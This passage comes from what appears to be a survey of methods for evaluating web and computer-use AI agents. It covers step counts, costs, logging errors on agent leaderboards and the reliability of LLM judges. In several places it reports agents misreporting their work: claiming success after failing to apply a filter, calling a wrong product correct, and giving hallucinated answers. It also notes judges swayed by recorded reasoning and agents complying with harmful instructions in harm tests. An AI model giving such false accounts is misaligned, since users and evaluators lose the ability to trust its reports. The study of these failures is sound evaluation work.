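Claude Computer Use 3.7 is the best evidence that much of the gap is real. Like Operator, it saw only the visible part of the page. It had a limit of 50 steps and completed 56% of the tasks, compared with Operator's 61%, yet Xue and colleagues place it among the agents at about 1.0. They also describe Operator checking its own work, as when it selected blue instead of black for a jacket, noticed the mistake and corrected it. Such checks add browser actions however the software records them. Operator therefore probably did take longer routes, but 2.6 is not a reliable estimate of how much longer.

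Another benchmark puts the two companies' agents in the opposite order. In *UI-CUBE* (2025), OpenAI's computer-use-preview model took 1.6 times as many steps as humans overall, and Claude Computer Use 4.0 took 2.7 times as many. This doesn't contradict Xue and colleagues, because the Claude version is newer and the tasks are different, but it means a ratio from one benchmark can't serve as a general rating of a company's agents.

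### Steps among coding agents

Recent results from programming show that step counts can be only weakly related to success. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 100 software engineering tasks, with five attempts at each, and defines a step as one model turn. The median attempt took 33 steps with GPT-6 Astra and 166 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7%, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 67.3%, but took about a fifth as many steps as Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash took the most steps and had the fourth-highest score.

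Within each model, the length of an attempt was only weakly correlated with its score, with coefficients between −0.15 and +0.17. Extra steps may still help. Persistence may raise the score on a given task, but hard tasks may take more steps and earn lower scores, and the two effects could cancel out.

The fivefold range between models partly comes from differences in their tools. Vrdoljak and colleagues gave each model the tools its developer designed for it. GPT-6 Astra had only a command line, where a single command can search several files and print the results. Gemini 3.8 Flash had seven tools, with separate ones for searching, reading, listing and editing files. But Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6 all had the same six tools, and their medians were still 137, 160 and 73 steps. The list of tools can't explain the twofold difference among these three, though they may also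 differ in how many tools they use per turn.

### Tokens, time and money

Some researchers would avoid the problem by counting tokens, minutes or dollars instead of steps. These quantities matter to whoever pays for the agent or waits for it, and they don't depend on how a log is divided into steps. However, they don't measure the agent's route through a website, and each has its own difficulties.

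Tokens are the short pieces of text, or the equivalent for images, that a model reads and writes, so a token count measures how much material the model processed. Much of this material is repeated, because many scaffolds resend the earlier screenshots and replies with every call. In the flight search, suppose that each call contains the current observation and all the earlier ones. Agent A makes one call per action, so its ten calls contain 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 observations in total, while agent B's three calls contain 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Agent A would therefore need about nine times as much input for the same ten browser actions, which means more computing work but not less direct browsing.

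Token counts also depend on how the scaffold presents the page. Abhyankar and colleagues found that an accessibility tree could add thousands of tokens to every call. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, so equal counts from two companies' models may represent different amounts of text.

Time measures how long the user waits, and it can reveal inefficiency that step counts don't. In ComponentBench, agents that used an accessibility tree or numbered marks on the screenshot typically took as many steps as the human, but even the fastest combination of model and method took 3.7 times as long. Time can also separate agents with similar step counts. In one of Abhyankar and colleagues' tests, Agent S2 took 50 steps and just over 40 minutes to set up a restricted user account, while GTA1 took 54 steps and nearly twice as long.

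Both agents spent under 2% of that time carrying out actions and more than 85% on planning and checking by large models. Measured time therefore depends heavily on the speed of the model provider's servers, which can vary with demand, and on live sites it also depends on the speed of the site. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Qwen 3.8 Max took fewer steps than Gemini 3.8 Flash but had a longer median time (100 minutes against 40, both including grading).

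Parallel calls add more to an agent's cost than to its running time. At each step, GTA1 requests four suggestions at once from its planning model, then uses another call to choose between them. The four requests take little longer than one, but the user pays for all of them. With retries, a single step can involve up to 12 planning calls. A log with one entry per action would not show the number of calls or which ones ran in parallel.

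Measuring cost in money combines different kinds of work into one figure, which is convenient for a buyer. An Odysseys run of 100 steps with Opus 4.6 costs about $2.50. But the figure depends on prices, so an agent appears more efficient when its provider offers a discount, even if its behavior hasn't changed. A commercial product may be sold by monthly subscription, which gives no cost for a single run. Costs also rise faster than the number of steps when each call repeats the history, so a limit on steps affects the average cost per step.

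Published costs can also be hard to check. Abhyankar and colleagues report that GTA1 cost $2.43 per task on average. But the charges in their table, which they say cover all 39 tasks, add up to about $307, or $7.87 per task, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* counted some costs twice.

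## What logs leave out and what they wrongly include

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* double-counted some costs because its logs held two entries for the same model call. The error wasn't visible in the totals, which looked like ordinary prices. Omissions are just as easy to overlook, because a log can look complete without the agent's reasoning, its failed clicks or the last page it reached.

### Missing fields

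The six agents that Xue and colleagues tested in 2025 supplied different material for their logs:

| Agent | How the log describes an action | Screenshots | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | page element and operation | full page | final answer |
| Agent-E | page element and operation | full page | none reported |
| Browser Use | page element and operation | visible part | none reported |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 and 3.7 | operation and click coordinates | visible part | thinking mode, switched off for version 3.7 |
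| Operator | description copied from its web page | visible part | reasoning, accessibility tree |

Reasoning here means the text a model writes about what it intends to do and why. Without it, a reader can follow Operator's actions but has to guess their purpose. The same two actions, opening a filter menu and closing it again, could mean that an agent looked for a "nonstop" box the site doesn't have or that it opened the menu by mistake. A field can be missing because the developer withholds it or because researchers turn it off, as Xue and colleagues did with Claude's thinking mode to save money.

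The final answer matters most when the task is to find something out. If the log of the invented flight search ends when the agent sorts the results, a reader can't tell which flight the agent recommended, if any. But the answer is only the agent's account of its work, and it can be wrong. When a task asked for Nissan and Honda cars near Kentwood, Michigan, Browser Use's answer included one car in Wisconsin and another in California. Xue and colleagues list this answer among their examples of hallucination, and they designed their LLM judge to work without final answers.

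*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same caution in a program that checks whether an agent completed its task. The program treats the agent's reasoning, requested actions and final message as claims. It can use them to decide where to look for evidence, but it needs an observation of the result, such as a later screenshot or a saved file, to establish that the agent met a requirement.

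Failed clicks look successful in a log that records only the actions an agent requested. Leaving failed actions out makes the attempt look shorter than it was, possibly by a lot when the agent fails the task. Xue and colleagues found that agents took notably more steps on tasks they failed, mainly because they repeated actions or met unexpected pop-ups.

Some newer records are much fuller than those of 2025. Sun and colleagues used WebArena attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that include the agent's thought, its action, the page's address, a screenshot and an accessibility tree for every step. Browser Use can now also return its reasoning, screenshots and errors. However, OSReward, a 2026 collection of 1,019 attempts on four platforms, has no accessibility trees. Researchers can save every field when they control the scaffold, but they usually don't control a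 commercial product's scaffold.

### Screenshot timing

A log with one screenshot per action can still lack the most important one. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, a trajectory ends with the action $a_n$, and no observation follows it. Sun and colleagues write a trajectory that ends with an observation:

$$o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_T$$

This version has $T$ actions and $T+1$ observations, and the last observation shows the page after the final action.

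In the flight search, Agent A takes ten actions, the last of which is to sort the results by price. If its scaffold saves a screenshot before each action, the last screenshot shows the unsorted results. The log contains the click on the sort button, but no screenshot shows whether the order changed. If the scaffold treats the agent's answer as an eleventh action, it also saves a screenshot before the answer, which shows the results after the click.

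If a scaffold saves images only after each action, the log lacks the starting page. This matters when a reader needs to know what the agent changed, for example whether it added an item to the shopping basket or the item was already there.

Logs miss more of what happened on the page when an agent sends actions in batches. Agent B sends its ten actions in three model calls, so a scaffold that saves one screenshot before each call records only the empty form, the form after action 7 and the results after action 9. No screenshot shows the suggested airports the agent chose from or the results after sorting.

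Timing also affects how a reader interprets the images that were saved. For each dataset, Sun and colleagues state whether an image shows the page before or after the action with the same number. OSReward's images show the page before the action. VeriCUA accepts an image as evidence of an action's result only if the image was taken after the action. Someone who assumed the opposite about OSReward would think that every action took effect one step late and that the last one had failed. This mistake would make an agent with earlier screenshots look worse than one with later screenshots. Scaffolds can avoid the problem by saving one extra screenshot when the attempt ends.

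### Page structure and stored data

An accessibility tree can reveal things that are hard to see in a screenshot. In one WebArena attempt that Sun and colleagues describe, the final screen seems to show the cheap shoes the task required, but the tree shows that the page is a keyword search instead of the shop's category page and lists prices above the limit.

Sun and colleagues also ran VeriCUA on WebArena attempts using screenshots, the trees, or both. It found enough evidence to decide 33% of cases with screenshots alone, 75% with both, and 85% with trees alone. In the other cases it fell back on a model's initial judgement of the attempt. Its accuracy was 80.0% with screenshots, whether or not it also had the trees, and 76.7% with trees alone. Adding the trees therefore let the program cite evidence for many more verdicts but didn't make the verdicts more accurate overall, and the trees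 were not a full substitute for screenshots.

Neither images nor trees show everything that happened. A screen can display an edit that the agent never saved. In tests on Android phones, Sun and colleagues let VeriCUA read files and app databases after each attempt as well as look at the screen. The share of cases it could decide rose from 45% to 82%, while the number of failed attempts it wrongly passed stayed at 3 of 41. In one case, the agent recorded three clips when the task was to record one video. VeriCUA found the mistake by checking the phone's media store, while the two other methods in the comparison missed it. Researchers have similar access to the databases of WebArena's self-hosted sites, but not to those of live websites.

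### The grader's actions in the agent's log

Some logs contain actions that the agent never took. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) audits two public leaderboards, τ²-bench and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs different agents through a shared harness. Liu used the leaderboards' published files and ran no agents.

Most of the errors concern customer service tasks rather than browsing. In TAU-bench Airline, the audit's main benchmark, an agent exchanges messages with a simulated customer and uses tools to read or change flight reservations in a database. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* also covers web benchmarks, including Online-Mind2Web, but Liu's audit did not include their logs. The audit therefore shows how a log can be wrong but does not establish how often this happens with web agents.

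TAU-bench's software keeps a list of every action that runs during an attempt. To grade the attempt, it computes what the database should look like after a correct solution by resetting the data and running the benchmark's reference actions. These run through the same function as the agent's actions, so they are added to the same list. HAL then stores the whole list as the agent's actions.

Suppose a customer wants to move to an earlier flight. The agent looks up the reservation and then transfers the customer to a human. The reference solution looks up the customer, looks up the reservation and changes the flight. The stored list combines both sets of actions, so it has five although the agent took only two, and a reader would conclude that the agent changed the flight.

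Liu separated the agent's actions from the grader's by comparing each stored list with the tool calls in the model's raw output. Any action without a matching call came from the grader. The grader's actions appeared in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the agent called no tools but the list contained the complete reference solution, so a step-by-step comparison with the reference path would give the agent a perfect score.

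Removing the end of each list doesn't always remove the grader's actions. HAL's general-purpose scaffold, the Generalist, sends a closing message after transferring a customer to a human. The grader has already run by then, so its actions are in the middle of the list. Liu's first analysis looked for them only at the end and missed them in 73 attempts, an error Liu later corrected.

Liu also replayed the stored actions and graded the outcome again, using records whose reference solution has at least two actions, not counting actions that end the conversation. The new grade matched the recorded one in 70% of these records, and in 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions. The unfiltered lists could give the wrong grade because if an agent does nothing and the correct solution follows in its list, replaying the whole list produces the correct database.

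Any grader that replays a solution in the agent's own environment could cause the same error. WebArena seems less likely to have this problem because its graders have no reference actions to replay.

### Attempts without a grade

HAL's airline results also seemed to show that general-purpose agents do worse than specialised ones. HAL ran nine models with both the Generalist and Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for the benchmark. Liu compared the two scaffolds on the 41 of 50 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. In the published results, the Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower overall and did worse with eight of the nine models.

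The gap came from how the Generalist ends conversations. TAU-bench grades an attempt only after the agent uses a tool that closes the case, such as a transfer to a human, or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist finishes its work, sends one closing message and exits. Unless it has already transferred the customer, the attempt usually goes ungraded because no stop signal comes. HAL then stores a score of zero, which looks the same as a failure.

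The grader ran in 98% of Tool-Calling's attempts but only 51% of the Generalist's. When Liu graded the ungraded attempts under the benchmark's own rule, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% across all its models, and the 13-point gap between the two scaffolds disappeared.

Part of this increase calls for caution because, on tasks that only require the agent to look something up, TAU-bench passes any attempt that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent does nothing. Most of the Generalist's gain came from such tasks, though this weakness in the benchmark applied equally to Tool-Calling. On tasks that require a change to the database, where doing nothing fails, the Generalist's score still rose from 28% to 33%. Liu found 23 ungraded attempts that HAL had recorded as failures even though the agent had made the required change.

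The tie is also an average over models with very different results. After regrading, the Generalist was 11 points ahead with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11 points behind with o3. It still trailed for seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points, which is too little to be meaningful with one or two runs per model. According to HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous descriptions. The corrected scores are poor estimates of ability, but good evidence that the published gap came from the grading.

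### Model calls counted twice

HAL's doubled costs came from log entries nested inside other entries. Many scaffolds call a model through a wrapper, a library that gives different companies' models the same interface. The wrapper then calls the model company's own library. HAL's logging software writes an entry, called a span, for each call, so the same reply and token count appear in both the outer and inner spans. HAL added up the tokens in every span, so it counted the cost of one reply twice.

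The doubling happened only where spans were nested, which depended on the scaffold and the model's provider. Liu examined 134 runs, each covering a whole benchmark. The reported tokens were exactly twice the correct number in 70 runs and correct in 46. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, all ten runs with one scaffold had correct costs, while most runs with the other two scaffolds had costs that were roughly doubled. This uneven error made some agents look expensive compared with others that used as many tokens, whereas doubling every cost would have kept the agents in the same order.

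A March 2026 version of HAL's page *TAU-bench Airline* lists a cost of $149.98 for Claude Opus 4.1 with a high reasoning budget. Liu puts the true cost at half that, $74.99. The page warns that its costs ignore savings from caching, but it doesn't mention duplicate spans. Both figures are plausible for 50 tasks, so a reader could find the error only by checking the spans. Counting every span as a model call would inflate the number of calls in the same way.

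### New graders on old logs

τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench, has a command that grades stored logs again with newer software. Liu found that this can change a score drastically even when the log stays the same.

In the benchmark's telecom tasks, the customer and the agent each have their own tools. In "solo" recordings, the agent works without a customer and uses both sets. The grading software identifies solo recordings by checking for one specific agent name, but four solo files had a slightly different name. The software therefore rebuilt their environment without the customer's tools. Each replayed call to one of those tools returned a "not found" message, and the software issued a warning and continued. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points. Another solo file, which had the expected name, kept its original score, so the name check was almost certainly the cause.

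Deliberate changes to the grading also affect scores, so comparing an old score with a regraded one would confuse a change of grader with a difference between agents. One release revised the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 older attempts, 77 results changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. An announced correction to the banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth among 17 submissions.

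### Four checks and HAL's corrections

Liu proposes a check for each of the four errors:

| Check | What the leaderboard would publish or store | Error it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Graded fraction | The share of attempts that reached the grader | The Generalist's ungraded attempts |
| Cost from outermost spans | Cost without nested entries, and the ratio of all recorded usage to usage in the outermost spans | Doubled costs, which give a ratio of two |
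| Provenance of each action | Whether the agent, the simulated user or the grader produced it | Reference actions in the agent's list |
| Fixed grader versions | The version behind each score, and a list of results that change on regrading | Scores that move because the grader changed |

A leaderboard could add the graded fraction and the cost ratio to its existing results as single numbers, but they only show that something is wrong. HAL would still have had to grade the missing attempts to learn the Generalist's accuracy. For the last check, Liu also wants the software to stop when too many replayed tool calls return different results from the original ones, which would have prevented the false telecom scores.

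Provenance is the check most directly relevant to comparing agents' actions. If every entry were labeled with its source, a researcher could remove the grader's actions. Web agents' logs would also need labels for the scaffold and harness. For example, Xue and colleagues started every task on a given page, and a log that includes the loading of that page should not count it as the agent's first step. Waits that the scaffold inserts and retries that it makes on its own should not count as the agent's steps either. A correct label doesn't guarantee that an entry is accurate, since an agent could falsely claim to have finished the task.

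Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. According to Liu, a maintainer replied on 7 October that the team had reproduced all three. By then, HAL had added notes to its pages, dated 5 October. The cost note explains that some replies were counted twice because of nested spans, and that the error varies between rows. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers can't compare directly with Tool-Calling's. It also tells users to remove the reference actions before analysing the records, and warns that some of these actions are in the middle of the records.

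As of 3 November, HAL had not recalculated the costs or changed the archived logs. It had gone further with an earlier problem. *TAU-bench Airline* records that in December 2025 HAL removed the results of a third airline scaffold because the scaffold's examples included tasks from the test. The τ²-bench maintainers had not replied to Liu's report by 3 November, and a volunteer's fix for the name check was still waiting for approval.

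A note on a website doesn't reach someone who downloaded the logs before October or who copied a score into a paper, so Liu also suggests that maintainers include a machine-readable corrections file in the dataset. The file would list each known error, the records it affects and the rule for correcting them.

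## How missing detail affects those who judge from logs

LLM judges and people who review an attempt afterwards usually rely on the log for evidence. If one agent's log is more detailed than another's, judges may be wrong about one agent more often than the other, and readers could take those errors for a difference in ability.

### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

Xue and colleagues built a judge named WebJudge for Online-Mind2Web. Its inputs are the task description $T$, the list of actions $A$ and the screenshots $I$, and its output $O$ is either success or failure:

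$$O = \text{Evaluator}(T, A, I)$$

WebJudge works in three stages. A language model first extracts the task's requirements, called key points. For the flight search, these would be the two cities, the date, a nonstop flight and the lowest price. The model then describes each screenshot and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5, and WebJudge keeps those that reach a threshold. Finally, the model receives the task, the key points, the chosen screenshots and the full list of actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded. *FocusMem* (2026), which uses WebJudge to grade agents, sets the threshold at 3 and passes at most fifty screenshots to the last stage.

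WebJudge selects some of the screenshots because the last one alone may not show a filter that was visible earlier, and all of them together may be more than the model can handle. But it can't select a screenshot that the scaffold never saved. Agent B's three screenshots don't show the sorted results, so WebJudge would have only the action list as evidence that the sorting worked.

Xue and colleagues compared WebJudge's verdicts with human ones for six agents. They agreed in 83.6% of cases when WebJudge ran on GPT-4o and in 85.7% when it ran on o4-mini. Three earlier judges, which need different parts of the log, did worse:

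| Judge | Screenshots | Action list | Agent's reasoning | Final answer | Agreement with humans, using GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Evaluation | last one | yes | no | not essential | 79.4% |
| AgentTrek | yes | yes | required | no | 66.9% (three agents) |
| WebVoyager | all | no | no | required | 73.9% (five agents) |
| WebJudge | selected | yes | no | no | 83.6% |

The averages cover different agents because some logs lack details that a judge needs. AgentTrek has no results for Operator or the two Claude agents, and WebVoyager has none for SeeAct, which returns no final answer. Autonomous Evaluation graded SeeAct, so it can evidently work without a final answer.

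### What WebJudge gives up

Xue and colleagues left out reasoning and final answers partly so that WebJudge could grade every agent on the same basis. They also found that final answers often contained false claims, which led the WebVoyager judge to pass failed attempts. Relying mainly on screenshots has the further advantage that the judge reads less text written by language models, which language models tend to favour.

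This choice can lead to misjudgments when the result of the task is an answer. Suppose an agent asked to find the cheapest flight sorts the flights correctly but recommends the second-cheapest. Every key point is visible in the screenshots, so WebJudge would probably pass the attempt despite the wrong recommendation. If the scaffold records the answer as one more action, the answer may appear in the action list WebJudge receives. Whether WebJudge can detect the mistake therefore depends on how the scaffold writes its log.

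The 85% agreement between WebJudge and the human annotators is a poor measure of how much missing detail affects verdicts, because the annotators also worked from the task description, the actions and the screenshots. When that material doesn't contain the answer, the annotators and WebJudge can reach the same wrong verdict.

Alternatively, the judge can read the answer but give more weight to the screenshots. For tasks from two other benchmarks, *FocusMem* gives a judge the final answer and the last five screenshots, with instructions that describe the screenshots as authentic. This suits tasks whose evidence is on the last few pages, but five screenshots may not show a filter that the agent set early on.

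### The same judge with different inputs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 1,302 attempts at tasks from five web benchmarks. The agents ran on four models, and six experts reviewed the attempts. Two experts labelled a subset and agreed on success in 89.3% of cases, so even a very good judge could not be expected to match one expert every time.

The main measure was precision, the share of attempts the judge passed that had succeeded. The best of the 12 judges, GPT-4o with the final page's accessibility tree, reached 69.8%, so about three in ten of the attempts it passed were failures. The benchmarks' own fixed rules had a precision of 83.8% but passed only 55.9% of the attempts that had succeeded, a measure called recall. For example, one rule rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because it accepted only the park's name.

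The experts' labels are also open to dispute. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a review of 30 attempts that the experts had labelled as successes, and disputes eight of those labels. A stricter definition of success would lower the judges' measured precision further.

Lù and colleagues also gave one judge, based on GPT-4o mini, different views of the final page. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of attempts the judge passed for each real success:

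$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{attempts passed}}{\text{real successes}}$$

| View of the final page | Precision | Recall | Attempts passed per 100 real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 121 |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 140 |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 132 |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 122 |

If these ratios held for two agents that each succeeded on 40% of tasks, the judge would report a success rate of 56% for the agent whose log had a tree and 49% for the one whose log had a screenshot. The gap would come entirely from the logs. A better judge model would narrow it, but for all four models that Lù and colleagues tested with both kinds of log, recall was three to eight points higher with the tree. Precision was higher with the tree for some models and lower for others. Lù and colleagues suggest that extra information may distract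 the judge, since adding the tree to the screenshot lowered precision, but the evidence is weak because the drop was 2.4 points with one small model.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 human-labelled attempts by phone agents. They gave a simple judge three screenshots from each attempt, with or without the agent's reasoning and a tree of the screen's elements. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, accuracy was 87.1% from screenshots alone, 88.8% with reasoning added and 89.9% with both added. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, accuracy stayed between 83.8% and 84.1% whatever the judge received. The effect of a missing field may therefore depend on the judge model.

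Reasoning helped GPT-5-mini on average, but it can also mislead a judge. In one case from Lù and colleagues, an agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second product in the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the judge accepted this. In another, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed success, which the judge repeated in its explanation. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) shows that verdicts can change when only the recorded reasoning changes. A judge that reads reasoning might therefore treat Operator, whose log has none, more strictly than an agent that describes its progress confidently.

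Leaving reasoning out doesn't prevent every error of this kind. When a user asked for the driving time between two places in Pittsburgh, an agent found it but then reported that the task was impossible. The judge had a screenshot showing the time and passed the attempt, overlooking the agent's last action.

### Reading the machine instead of the log

Some facts never reach the log because the agent never saw them. *ProRe* (2025) describes an agent that gave a wrong answer because its screen showed only part of some event names. A judge with the same screenshots cannot find the full names.

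A program that checks the application directly can avoid this problem. In *OpenComputer* (2026), such a program agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for an LLM judge that could request extra screenshots. The gap was wider for agents that mixed clicks with other kinds of action and for applications that relied on a command line, where a screenshot shows only the latest lines of output. A judge may therefore be less accurate for an agent that writes scripts than for one that clicks, even on the same tasks.

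*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared three ways of judging whether an agent had caused harm, such as by altering a user's stored payment details. The first judge read only the agent's log. In the browser and file-system tests, the log contained the agent's tool calls and final message. In OS-Harm, a set of 150 attempts at desktop tasks, it contained the agent's reasoning and code at each step and a description of the last screen. The second judge had no log but could inspect the machine's files and stored data with read-only tools. The third had both the log and the tools. All three used the same model and the same definition of harm.

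| Test | Confirmed harms | Judge with log | Judge with machine | Either of these two | One judge with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 22 | 23% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| File system | 44 | 68% | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% | 69% |

The log was least useful in the browser. Setia and colleagues point out that a reader can tell what a typed command does from its text but can't tell what a click does from the click alone, which may explain part of the gap. In one case, an agent saved a decoy payment card instead of the user's. The log showed that it saved a card, but not that the card was the wrong one.

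The judge given the log caught ten harms that the judge given the machine's record missed. In most of these, the agent had gone along with a harmful instruction but left the machine unchanged. The judge given the machine's record also raised more false alarms, flagging 14 of 86 harmless OS-Harm attempts, compared with six for the judge given the log.

Giving one judge both the log and access to the machine worked less well than combining two separate verdicts, though the difference was only one harm in the browser and file-system tests. On OS-Harm, the judge with both made about half as many tool calls as the judge with only the machine (12.6 against 24.1). It seems to have checked less because it already had an account of what happened.

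The judge with the log made a single model call, whereas the judge with the machine could investigate at length, so some of the second judge's advantage may come from extra work. The human labels for OS-Harm came from people who had read the logs, which could favour the judge that did the same. Setia and colleagues also ran each browser and file-system task only once. These limitations are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 23% against 95%, but the browser figure is based on 22 harms. Researchers who test agents on live websites also can't inspect the sites' databases.

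### Answers without evidence on the screen

On live websites, a judge can instead check whether the agent saw the facts in its answer. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) has 220 tasks for live sites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. For each task, people listed the facts an agent would need to see, such as the price and warranty terms of a protection plan, without prescribing how to reach them.

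An attempt at task $t$ gets three marks, each 0 or 1. The first, $s(t)$, records whether the answer appears to complete the task. The second, $e(t)$, records whether the screenshots contain the required facts, and the third, $g(t)$, whether those facts support the answer's main claims. The results are three success rates over the set of tasks $T$:

$$\text{TSR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_t s(t), \quad \text{ESR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_t s(t)\,e(t), \quad \text{GSR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_t s(t)\,e(t)\,g(t)$$

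| Agent, English tasks | Task success (TSR) | Required facts also seen (ESR) | Claims also supported (GSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1% | 70.0% | 55.7% |
| Claude | 80.0% | 57.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT | 70.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% |

Claude was ten points ahead of GPT on task success but almost 16 points behind when success also required supported claims. On the Korean tasks, Claude led GPT by 17 points on task success and still led by about three under the stricter requirement, so the reversal may not be general. All three agents lost a large share of their apparent successes in both languages. In one attempt, an agent described the medical site WebMD's content on burnout, although it had seen only a page of loosely related search results.

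A correct answer from the model's memory counts as unsupported, which is reasonable for prices and opening times because they change. But GSR therefore measures whether the agent checked its answer, not whether the answer was true. Three people reviewed the 27 Gemini attempts that the judge had marked as successful without the required facts, and all three agreed with the judge on 25.

Nam and colleagues ran every agent in the same browser software, which saved screenshots the same way for each one. If researchers applied the method to logs from different scaffolds, an agent could lose marks because its scaffold had not saved the relevant image. An agent that reads page text could also see a price further down the page that no screenshot shows.

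How often a judge agrees with humans also depends on the form in which it receives the log. Nam and colleagues had their judge first write down the relevant text and visual details from the screenshots, then decide from these notes. It agreed with humans in 89% to 97% of cases, depending on the length of the attempt. When the same model judged the same attempts directly from images, agreement was between 58% and 72%. But any detail missing from the notes is lost to the later stages. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the notes didn't include what the photo showed.

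### How much of a log a person needs

Most of a full log is irrelevant to people who check an agent's work, which is the opposite of the problem a judge has when fields are missing. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 attempts by Browser Use agents from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs for Online-Mind2Web and AssistantBench, a benchmark of research questions. Two researchers separately marked the steps that someone would need to trace or verify the answer. These included search terms, filters and sorting as well as the facts themselves, but not scrolling, failed attempts or pages that blocked the agent.

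The attempts averaged 12.26 steps, only 3.09 of which held evidence. Agents visited an average of 5.18 pages per attempt, and 2.20 of them held evidence. Marking all 96 attempts took about 20 hours, or around 12 minutes each, which is manageable for a study but slow for someone who wanted to save time by using an agent.

A shorter log would be easier to check if it kept the right steps, but any step can be missing from a log. If each step independently has a 10% chance of being missing, and three steps hold evidence, the chance that at least one of the three is missing is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%. Agent C's one-line summary can't be checked, although it is quick to read.

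Zhang and colleagues built a tool, also named HANSEL, that uses a language model to find the evidence pages and reopens them with the agent's filters and searches in place. It found 86.3% of the pages the researchers had marked as evidence, and 80.2% of the pages it chose were marked. In a study with 14 people, those who verified an answer correctly did so faster and with less effort with the tool. It still misses about one evidence page in seven, so a user who sees only its selection may never see the page with the mistake.

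### Error rates for each agent

An average agreement rate can hide large differences between agents. With o4-mini, the Autonomous Evaluation judge's verdicts matched human verdicts on 86% of Browser Use's attempts but only 68% of Claude Computer Use 3.7's. The judge is given only the last screenshot, and Xue and colleagues found that its verdicts on Operator's attempts matched human ones less often as the attempts got longer.

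WebJudge's agreement is more even, but its errors differ in direction. The last two columns below follow from the percentages that Xue and colleagues published for WebJudge with o4-mini on 300 tasks:

| Agent | Success rate, humans | Success rate, WebJudge | Agreement | Real successes it failed | Real failures it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% | 25% | 10% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% | 26% | 9% |
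| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% | 24% | 5% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% | 31% | 6% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% | 24% | 10% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% | 16% | 17% |

WebJudge was more lenient with Operator than with any other agent. It marked 17% of Operator's failed runs as successes, about twice the average for the other five agents, and it marked a smaller share of successful runs as failures for Operator than for any other agent. As a result, Operator's lead over Claude 3.7 was 11 points according to WebJudge but only five according to the human annotators.

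Operator's log, with its long runs of screenshots, may be part of the reason. A stronger agent's failures may also come closer to success and be harder to spot. A judge can make larger errors for some agents than for others even when the logs have the same format. Lù and colleagues ran all their agents with the same toolkit, yet on WebArena their GPT-4o judge overestimated Qwen2.5-VL's success rate by 19 points and the other three models' by five to nine. The judge placed Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, whereas the experts placed Qwen2.5-VL nine points below.

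A judge's two kinds of error determine the success rate it reports. If $p$ is the agent's real success rate, $a$ the share of failures that the judge passes and $b$ the share of successes that it fails, the reported rate is

$$\hat{p} = p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a$$

Researchers who know $a$ and $b$ can solve this for $p$, but only if both values are for the agent being judged. Correcting Operator's 58.3% with Claude 3.7's error rates would give 73%, far above the 61.3% that humans found.

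Anyone who compares agents with an LLM judge should therefore have people label a sample of each agent's attempts, and report agreement and both kinds of error for each agent. Precision alone is not enough. Across 30 combinations of judging method and model, Wang, Gu and colleagues found no correlation between a judge's precision and how well it ranked phone agents, but a correlation of 0.90 for a score that combined precision with recall. The samples also need to be fairly large, because if a judge marks a quarter of an agent's successes as failures, an estimate of that rate from 50 successes has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Where possible, the people labeling the attempts should see the final answer and the site itself as well as the log, because two people who read the same incomplete log can agree without knowing what it left out.

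## Translating different logs into one vocabulary

One possible way to make the step counts in two logs comparable is canonicalisation, which means rewriting differently worded log entries into one fixed vocabulary of actions. Researchers can apply it to existing logs without running the agents again. Human labels on a sample of attempts can correct an agent's reported success rate, but they don't make step counts comparable.

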